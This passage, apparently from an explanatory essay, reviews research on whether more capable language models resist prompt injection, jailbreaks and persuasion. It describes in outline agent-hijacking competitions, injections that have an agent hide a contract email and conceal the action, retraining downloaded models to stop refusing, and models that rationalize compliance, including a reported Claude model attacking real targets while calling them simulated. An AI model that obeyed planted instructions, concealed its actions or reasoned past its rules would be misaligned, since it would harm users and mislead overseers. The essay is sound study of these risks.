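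Larger models weren't always less agreeable, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave in more than the smallest Ministral. Agreeableness also depended on what the user wanted. In another experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five models never made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the legitimate requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure. A clear rule tied to a fact the model could check seems to have protected even a very agreeable model. The smallest Ministral broke the rule, mostly when the user claimed authority, a tactic that worked in 36% of the conversations where it was used.

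Sycophancy makes many current models easier to steer than the human evidence suggests. But it seems to come largely from how developers train models, so there is no strong reason to expect it to grow with capability, as rationalization supposedly does in people. Researchers could test this by taking one partly trained model, varying how much the rest of its training rewards agreement, and measuring discrimination each time. If discrimination changes a lot while benchmark scores barely change, developers can treat agreeableness as a separate problem from capability.

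### Training, copies and repeated attempts

An employee might get a few phishing exercises a year. A developer can train a model on vast numbers of attacks and then update every copy on its own servers at once, which no employer can do with a human workforce. If the training carries over to new attacks, capable models could be made less exploitable than human evidence suggests.

Identical copies also share their weaknesses. Suppose a new scam has a 10% chance of working on any given target. If a thief sends it to 50 employees who differ from one another, it will fool about five on average and has a 99.5% chance of fooling at least one. If the thief sends it to 50 copies of a model that all respond alike, it has a 10% chance of fooling all 50 and a 90% chance of fooling none. A thief who needs to fool only one target and can send only one round of messages should therefore choose the people.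 But the thief can often rent the same model, test scams on it in private until one works, and then use that scam on every copy. Real copies don't respond exactly alike, because they have different instructions and some randomness in their answers, so a scam that works in private may fail on the copies the thief is targeting.

Attackers can easily practise on an AI model in private because it starts each conversation afresh. Nagging it within one conversation seems to achieve less. In tests by Basta and colleagues, models were most likely to give in at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, pressure and type of question. Starting a new conversation with a different approach is probably more productive, because the model, unlike a person, won't be wary of a repeat attempt. The company that runs the model can partly compensate by linking suspicious conversations and closing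 accounts, but it can't do this once someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

Downloading the model also gives an attacker its internals. The attacker can then calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use this to adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the model fail. The attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nobody can do either to a person, so the teams that searched for human weaknesses had to practise on imperfect substitutes for people.

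Lying to a model also carries less risk for the liar. Sperber and colleagues note that people who deceive their regular contacts damage their own reputations, which keeps many speakers honest whether or not anyone could have caught them. A model in a new conversation can't hold a speaker's earlier lies against them. But models don't get tired, and Troy Hunt blamed tiredness for his own lapse.

| Difference from people | Effect on how exploitable models are | What would test it |
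|---|---|---|
| Training on vast numbers of attacks | Lowers it | Whether models resist kinds of attack that their training left out |
| Identical copies | Raises it once an attack works | How often an attack found on one copy works on copies with other instructions |
| No memory between attempts | Raises it | Whether success within a fixed number of tries falls when the operator links attempts |
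| Access to internals | Raises it | How many fewer tries attackers need with the downloaded model |
| Little cost to lying | Raises it | Whether attempts fall when operators can identify and ban attackers |
| No fatigue | Lowers it | Whether attacks work more often late in a long session |

Most of these conditions apply to weak and strong models alike. They affect whether a capable model will be secure, but they give little evidence about whether it will be more secure than a less capable one. For example, an attacker with unlimited retries may beat both models but need far more tries against the more capable one.

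### What the analogy can still show

Human evidence does show that a system can have high general intelligence, descend from generations of ancestors whom others tried to deceive, and still give away its password in response to a well-timed email. One such case refutes the claim that general intelligence guarantees robustness. Narrow skill doesn't guarantee it either. A superhuman Go program lost to an opponent that FAR.AI specially trained, and this evidence doesn't depend on an analogy to people.

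Studies of people can't show that capable AI will inevitably be exploitable, because they can't rule out that greater capability, better training and faster updating could prevent exploitation. People differ too little in ability, can't set aside their inherited defences and never learn from millions of attacks at once. Only experiments on models that differ in capability and little else could rule this out.

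## Does robustness rise with capability in AI models?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues including Gleave attacked language models of many sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, without first training them to resist attacks. Pythia models are weak by current standards, but their developers trained every size in the same way on the same public text. The largest one tested has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen2.5 models are much better for their size, but those tested cover a narrower range, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

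### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues trained the models on six classification tasks. In two, the models decide whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive. In two others, they judge how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answers are. The last two are simple comparisons, such as whether the first word in a prompt is longer than the second. The attacks added a short string to the text, either a random one or one found by searching for a string that would make the model answer wrongly. The researchers left out examples that a model got wrong before the attack, since these would have made weak models look easier to attack.

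Whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the main attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness.

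Differences in accuracy on unaltered text don't explain this pattern. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, that accuracy rose from 86% to 96% for film reviews and from 88% to 96% for word lengths, but the models became harder to attack only on film reviews. These experiments estimate A(c, 0), the attack success rate without any targeted defence. It fell with model size on one task, stayed level on another and rose over part of the range on a third. Greater capability alone therefore sometimes improves robustness, but not reliably.

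Larger models did take more computing power to attack, because the attacks query the model repeatedly and each query takes more computing power on a larger model. Larger Pythia models also took more rounds of search to break, though Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. The attacks still needed little computing power. On spam, an attacker could break about half of the examples with a millionth of the computing power originally used to train a Pythia model.

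Howe and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 chat models harmful questions and attacked the ones they refused. Larger models were steadily more robust. Unlike the classifiers, the chat models had already had safety training from their developer, and the researchers suggest that larger models had learned more from it. This fits their finding that larger models need fewer examples in adversarial training, but they had no chat models without safety training for comparison. A simpler explanation may be that many of the smallest model's refusals were borderline, so even a weak attack could reverse them. Before any attack, that model refused only 56% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest.

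It is hard to know how far these results extend, because classifying spam doesn't involve choosing whose instructions to follow, and nearly meaningless strings are very different from persuasive lies.

Earlier research was also mixed. Howe and colleagues cite studies of image classifiers in which larger networks and more unlabelled training data increased robustness. Two later studies measured how robustness grows with the computing power used for adversarial training, and concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. For language models, a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues found a weak link between model size and resistance to human attackers, but it compared only three sizes.

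### Two competitions to hijack AI agents

Nearly all released models have had safety training. Some of the largest tests of these models are public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company that pays people for successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 leading models, and participants got every model to commit every type of violation. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect injections in 27.1%.

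Zou and colleagues report "limited correlation" between a model's robustness and its size, capability or use of extra computing power while answering. They found that more capable models tended to be less vulnerable, but they discount this because of exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. These exceptions show that other factors matter too, but capability could still affect robustness, since a moderate correlation would allow many such pairs.

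*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect injections. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's inbox, which includes a marketing email with instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user.

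Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule makes the relative gap look wider, because Opus was less likely to hide what it had done. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in roughly 2%. Gemini failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13.

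The average success rate in this competition was about 3%, far below the 27.1% for indirect injections a few months earlier. The drop isn't a good measure of progress because the earlier figure is per session, the later one is per attempt, and the later competition added the concealment rule.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that exploit weaknesses only a very capable model could have should fail on simpler models, but there was little sign of this, at least among the attacks people found.

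### How much a weak correlation can tell

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Across 13 models, the correlation between benchmark score and attack success rate was −0.31 (p = 0.3). More capable models were harder to hijack on average, but chance could easily produce a trend that weak. With so few models, the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much harder to hijack or somewhat easier.

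The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks worked 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. That conclusion seems right for leading models, but capability may matter more across a wider range of models. If the models' scores were spread twice as widely, the correction for range restriction would change the correlation from −0.31 to about −0.55.

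Several features of the competition add noise. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and people chose which models to attack and could reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere. But participants couldn't see the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so favouritism probably didn't determine the ranking. A bigger problem is that the organizers switched off step-by-step reasoning for 10 of the 13 models. Most of the capability scores came from a separate organization, Epoch AI, and if it tested those models with reasoning on, the scores overstate the capability of the versions people attacked.

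A more recent test shows how much one model can change the result. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the same agent software. Reflection AI planted one fixed message in emails and other material the agents read. It counted how often each agent carried out the attacker's goal in 949 trials, and how many ordinary tasks each completed without an attack. Across all 11 models, attack success and task completion correlate at −0.31, by coincidence the same as in the competition. Without Nemotron 3 Ultra, the correlation is −0.84.

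Nemotron completed only 61% of the ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 1.2% of trials. Reflection AI attributes the low attack rate partly to the model not acting at all. An incompetent agent can look secure because it can't follow the attacker's instructions either. Howe's team avoided this problem by excluding examples that a model got wrong before the attack. Simple attack success rates for agents don't exclude such failures, so they may understate how much capability improves robustness. But the −0.84 estimate isn't reliable either, because it depends on dropping a model that didn't fit the trend, and the more capable models may also have had more safety training.

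Older benchmarks mostly measure how often a single harmful prompt works, and capability seems to have a clearer effect on that measure. Conley and Chang (2026) say in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, that meta-analyses link this way of reporting to capability scaling rather than to real progress in safety. In their own tests of leading closed models, attacks spread over several messages produced a different ranking of the models than single prompts did. A more capable model may be much better at recognizing a crude request but only slightly better at resisting an attacker who adapts.

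### Where injection robustness stands now

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. The table below covers models from the few months before that, along with Reflection AI's Beam. The figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and Reflection AI.

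| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Instructions in documents, emails and web pages | 4.8% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions in documents, emails and web pages | 8.5% | ctsd |
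| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 3.8% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 2.9% | Cross |
| Beam | One fixed attack, 949 trials | 3.1% | Reflection AI |

Opus 5 appears three times with three different injection rates, so it makes little sense to give a model a single rate. The 0% rate comes from 129 scenarios, so the true failure rate on similar ones could still be as high as about 2.3%, and a better attacker might succeed more often than that.

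In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. Indirect injections, which reach the model through content such as an email or web page, worked almost 300 times as often as direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol. They matter more for an agent's user, who may never see that content.

The number of attempts and the type of task still make a big difference. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When it operated a graphical interface with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, that last figure was still 57.1%. Reflection AI had Gray Swan attack Beam with an automated program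 that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the program eventually succeeded in most injection scenarios.

Resistance has improved quickly. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 was better than its main rivals on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others. By July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.5 figures may come from a different set of attacks, but those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are directly comparable.

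For the leading models, then, a single hidden instruction usually fails, while a persistent attacker can still get through in some settings.

### Capability and defence rise together

It is tempting to treat this improvement as a benefit of greater capability. But newer models have also had more training against attacks, and a trend over releases can't separate the two. For small changes, the change in attack success is roughly:

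change in A ≈ a × (change in c) + b × (change in d)

Suppose attack success falls by 20 percentage points between two releases. Better defences might account for the whole drop, or greater capability might account for 15 points and better defences for 5. Capability might also have raised attack success by 10 points while better defences lowered it by 30. Even a steady improvement in robustness is therefore compatible with the claim that capability adds weaknesses.

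Developers have put more effort into defense. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker had planted instructions, and reported that this lowered attack success without much loss of ordinary performance. OpenAI has also built an automated attacker, called GPT-Red. The organizers of the indirect injection contest gave each developer the attacks on its own models, so a later model could do better partly because its developer trained it on those attacks.

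The fact that a model was trained to resist prompt injections doesn't show how much the training helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the indirect injection competition, months after Google DeepMind described its training. The open-weight models, including SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injections, were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT models.

Models that one company released at about the same time have probably had similar safety training, so comparing them partly separates the effect of capability from the effect of training. In Dziemian's competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. This supports the idea that capability helps, but three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six even if capability made no difference.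 OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 seem to show the opposite order. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The names (sun, earth and moon) suggest that Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest. The differences are small, but they give no sign that size helped.

Other comparisons hold the model fixed and change only the defence. Reflection AI repeated its test after adding a short policy to each agent's instructions, telling it to treat anything it reads while working as information and never as commands. The attack success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, and from 17.9% to 0.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 0.0% without the policy. A few sentences of instructions brought the older DeepSeek model close to the newer one's result, so the difference between the two releases may not be due to greater capability.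 The test used a single crude attack, and the policy may be much less effective against someone who tries to get around it.

Safeguards outside the model can have just as large an effect. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's tests of browser agents with reasoning on, in which attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Attempts to hijack an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 50.7% of the time without safeguards. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 therefore lowered the success rate more than the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 did, and even that change probably included better safety training.

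Occasionally, a newer model is more robust without being more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than the earlier Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic said had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The Decoder later reported that Opus 5 did best on Gray Swan's benchmark. If both results refer to the same benchmark, Opus 5 outperformed Mythos 5 without being more capable, more likely because Anthropic had improved its defences in the meantime.

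## Do better comprehension and reasoning open new ways to attack a model?

Since better defences can hide new weaknesses, it helps to look at how capability could create them in the first place. There are at least three ways, which harmless examples can illustrate:

- Comprehension. A web page includes a sentence in Welsh asking readers to mention daffodils. A model that can't read Welsh ignores it, while one that can may work daffodils into its summary.
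- Competence. A note in a shared calendar tells an AI assistant to move every meeting to Thursday. A weak model tries to obey but enters the dates wrongly, so nothing changes. A stronger model moves the meetings.
- Rationalization. A reader tells a model never to give away the ending of a novel, then asks why a character seems nervous. The model reasons that the reader has probably finished the book, though nothing suggests this, and reveals the ending.

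Researchers can detect poor comprehension or competence with a control condition in which the user openly asks for the same thing as the attacker. If the model still doesn't do it, its failure to obey the attacker is not a sign of robustness. Rationalization is harder to measure because researchers have to judge the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

### Safety training that covers less than the model understands

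In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt attributed some jailbreaks to a mismatch in training. A model learns to understand language from an enormous range of text, including rare languages and odd formats, but it learns to refuse harmful requests from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not refuse it, whereas a less capable model wouldn't have understood the request. They concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve this, and that safety training would have to become as broad as the models' capabilities.

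Greater capability can widen or narrow the gap between the requests a model understands and those its safety training covers. Suppose a model understands 60% of the unusual forms a request could take, and its safety training works on 50%, which leaves 10% exposed. If a better model understands 80% and its safety training works on 60%, the exposed share doubles to 20%. But if the better model also applies its safety training more broadly, so that it works on 75%, the exposed share falls to 5%.

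*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, and put them to five open-weight models in several languages. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 72% of the prompts in Hindi, about 66% in Marathi, Bengali and English, and 59% in Punjabi. The researchers suggest that persuasion works better in languages a model knows well, and that the low rate in Punjabi reflects weak language skills rather than safety.

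English doesn't fit that explanation, since most of these models probably know it best. This could be because developers also do most of their safety training in English. If so, the most exposed languages would be those that a model knows well but has had little safety training in.

The ranking of languages depends heavily on one model, though. Hindi comes first because of Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English. Across the other four models, attacks succeed most often in Bengali (76%), followed by Marathi and Hindi (about 74%) and Punjabi (67%). Nanda also explicitly refused 60% of the prompts in Bengali and 55% in Punjabi, compared with 15% in Hindi. A model that refuses outright has probably understood that something is wrong, so Nanda's low attack success rates in Bengali and Punjabi don't look like simple confusion.

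Part of the effect may come from the model's writing ability rather than its reading comprehension. In a small follow-up with Punjabi prompts, Mondal and colleagues found that requiring answers in English raised the success rate from 69% to 82%. The prompts were the same, so better comprehension probably doesn't explain the increase. The answers were probably more harmful because the model writes more competently in English than in Punjabi.

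The study also gives some evidence that larger models are safer. On questions about physical harm in the four Indian languages, persuasion worked about 47% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B and 46% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with an average of 72% on the original five models. Mondal and colleagues emphasize that persuasion still worked on these two additional models.

### Models too incompetent to hijack

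Soon after researchers began attacking AI agents systematically, they noticed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This pattern appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives agents tools for jobs such as email, banking and shopping, and plants an attacker's instructions in the text they read. Debenedetti and colleagues called the result perhaps unsurprising, because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it.

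An attack that plants an instruction succeeds only if the agent accepts the instruction and then carries it out successfully. Suppose a weak agent accepts half of all planted instructions but completes only a fifth of those, so attacks succeed 10% of the time. A strong agent that accepts only a fifth but completes nine-tenths of those is much harder to fool, yet attacks on it succeed 18% of the time.

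*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets us roughly separate the two probabilities. The researchers gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs, and planted instructions with 56 malicious aims in files and other material that the agents would read. They measured the attacks' success in two ways. A language model read each run and judged whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and automatic checks looked for concrete evidence of the attacker's goal, such as an altered file.

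| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs judged hijacked | Attacked runs with concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

The judge found hijacking slightly more often in the small Llama model than in GPT-5, but GPT-5 left concrete evidence much more often. This pattern also appears across the 18 models with a score for ordinary tasks. That score correlates only 0.07 with how often the judge found hijacking, but 0.46 with how often the checks found evidence. So the better agents were about as easy to influence as the others, but more likely to finish what the attacker wanted.

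Neither measure is exact. The checks can flag ordinary work as an attack, probably more often for agents that get more done. This may explain why GPT-5.4 has more cases with evidence of an attack than hijackings. The judge missed 24 of the 60 hijackings that human annotators found in a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The correlation of 0.46 is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.76.

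Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between the judge's results and scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. This suggests that more capable models were somewhat harder to hijack, but the comparison covers only 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.25.

Comparisons within model families are also mixed. The larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to hijack than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters was easier to hijack than the 14-billion version, and GPT-5 was easier to hijack than the smaller GPT-5 Nano. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so a user who only checked the result might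 not notice the attack.

INFUSE also compares longer and shorter runs of the same model. Models that typically took more steps were hijacked more often (a correlation of about 0.50), but a given model was no more likely to be hijacked on its longer runs. Because this second comparison concerns run length, it doesn't show what would happen if a model became more capable. Cutting runs short can also make an agent look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest hijacking rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness.

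A model's competence also affects how much damage a single failure does. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that models with stronger reasoning could do more harm when they answered unsafe questions. An attack success rate that counts every harmful answer equally would not measure this difference.

### Are capable models easier to persuade?

A model that understands arguments might be easier to persuade. Gleave worried about social engineering on the grounds that more capable models pick up more spurious correlations, or accidental associations, from their training data.

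*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tests whether a model can be argued out of a correct answer, a mild form of persuasion. Six models answered yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. The researchers then gave them false arguments over several rounds and rechecked their answers after each of the first four. The resistance score is the share of questions on which a model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth check.

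| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |

The larger Llama model resisted much better than the smaller one, mostly on general knowledge, but the larger Qwen model yielded more on average than its smaller counterpart. Huang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make larger ones more agreeable.

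Over four-fifths of the gap between the Qwen models comes from the hate speech questions, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. The score also favors models that start out wrong, because they have no right answer to give up. If the smaller Qwen model misjudged more posts at the start, it would look more resistant than it was. Dividing by the number of questions each model first got right would fix this. The larger model also did worse on medicine, so the reversal may be real, but it is weak evidence that scale makes models easier to persuade.

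A combination of several persuasion techniques worked better than the best single technique on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 7B, but worse on Llama 3B and Mistral 7B. This may be because some models can follow a complicated appeal that confuses others. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Qwen and Mistral models are equally large.

Some of these changes of mind may have little to do with argument, since one technique was simply to repeat the false claim, and a sycophantic model may give in to that without being convinced. Researchers could isolate the effect of comprehension by comparing good arguments with plain repetition. If better comprehension makes models easier to persuade, the advantage of good arguments over repetition should be larger in more capable models.

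### Reasoning past a rule

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so we can see how they justify breaking a rule. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful steps in such reasoning, has a category called "intent rationalization" for cases where a model makes a charitable assumption about who is asking and why, and treats it as permission to go ahead.

Yong and Bach found that many open-weight models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after developers trained them to reason about harmless subjects. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterward, the rates were between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model's reasoning justified complying, for example by concluding that someone who wanted to steal credit card details was probably a security tester. In more than 85% of the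 cases with such a justification, the reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal.

The model the researchers studied most closely already had a strong tendency to comply before it wrote any reasoning. As it wrote its excuses, its internal representation of the request as harmful grew weaker. Artificially strengthening this representation could restore refusals, which suggests that the excuses contributed to the failure.

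The results don't show that greater capability caused this behaviour. It appeared in models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't require a very capable model. At least 40% of the harmful answers came without any such argument. For one model with 7 billion parameters, adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety raised the refusal rate above 95% while preserving its reasoning performance. The more likely cause is that the developers taught the models to reason without teaching them to reason about safety.

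An experiment that kept the underlying model the same gives clearer evidence about the cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an OpenAI open-weight model a constitution, a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. They then trained both the resulting models and the original further, rewarding them for breaking the rule against harm. The models with a constitution learned to break the rule more slowly, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often as the original. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued in their reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

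The constitution had barely changed the models' scores on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following. So models of about the same capability differed greatly in how much they rationalized, probably because some had learned stronger rules to argue around. The extra rationalization didn't lead to more harmful answers. The original model often just treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

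Khursheed and colleagues cite similar results from other teams. Howe and Carroll (2025) found motivated reasoning in models that were rewarded for a behaviour and then given a constitution that opposed it. Colognese and Ward (2026) found more motivated reasoning in models that had learned to disapprove of cheating before they learned to cheat than in models that hadn't learned to disapprove. Both results fit the idea that rationalization comes from a conflict between a rule and a learned habit.

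Something similar may have happened outside such experiments. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. But a model that has spent much of its training in simulations could mistakenly believe this. To call the argument rationalization, we would need evidence that the model was already inclined to continue and that this inclination shaped its reasoning.

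### Thinking time as protection

The best evidence that reasoning helps a model resist attacks comes from experiments that give the same model more time to think. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked block where an attacker could write anything. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. More thinking usually reduced the attack success rate, often to nearly zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

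Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much thinking time it had. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, although the three settings in between were about equally hard to beat.

Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions:

- Ambiguous rules. Thinking helped little when an attacker could rephrase a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. A model can't reason its way to the right side of a line that nobody has drawn.
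- Very little thinking. When an attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a little more thinking at first made the attack work better. The researchers believe that the model had previously been unable to follow the attacker's instructions, which is the competence effect again.
- Unusually long thinking. At most settings, attacks worked more often on the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than on typical ones. This may mean that models get stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult cases could also cause both long thinking and failure.
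- Interference with thinking. An attacker can sometimes get a model to think less than it otherwise would, which makes it easier to fool.

More thinking has limits because it mainly helps a model apply its rules. The model also has to be able to tell instructions from data, have rules that cover the case, and know those rules. Similarly, effort helps people solve misleading puzzles only if they know the relevant rule.

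*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight models, controlling how long each one thought by cutting it off at a limit or prompting it to continue. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring 75%. It also went from keeping a secret from attackers around 60% of the time to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

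Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement against planted instructions mainly to a rule in their prompts against following any instructions in the data. If they are right, longer thinking made the models more likely to apply the rule, and so made a targeted defence work better. To confirm this, they would need to repeat the test without the rule and see whether extra thinking still helped.

The benefit reversed when Wu's team counted what appeared in the reasoning itself. As the thinking limit rose, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain that each additional token is another chance for a leak, just as each repeated attempt is another chance for an attack to succeed. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of a leak is about 1% within 100 tokens and 80%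 within 16,000.

When an attack affects a model's reasoning but not its final answer, the harm depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out. But if the reasoning follows a planted instruction that the final answer ignores, the user may suffer no harm. Hiding the reasoning only partly helps, because some models use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before they answer.

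In *Self-Jailbreaking*, by contrast, Yong and Bach's models became much less safe after learning to reason. The results probably differ because these models learned to reason without examples about safety, whereas OpenAI had given the o1 models safety training and Wu's prompts contained an explicit rule. Reasoning seems to protect a model that has a clear rule to apply and a reason to follow it.

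### Is it the same kind of rationalization?

To identify rationalization in a model, we need to know whether the conclusion came before the reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a harmless case by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Some models switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. A simple detector trained on a model's internal activity could predict this before the model had written any reasoning, and it performed as well as another language model that read the full reasoning afterwards.

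So the conclusion was at least partly settled in advance, as in human rationalization. But a model's written reasoning can also affect what it does. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that whether a model refused a harmful request varied much less when its reasoning was held fixed. In some models, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. An early inclination to comply may lead a model to begin with a convenient thought, which then makes compliance more likely.

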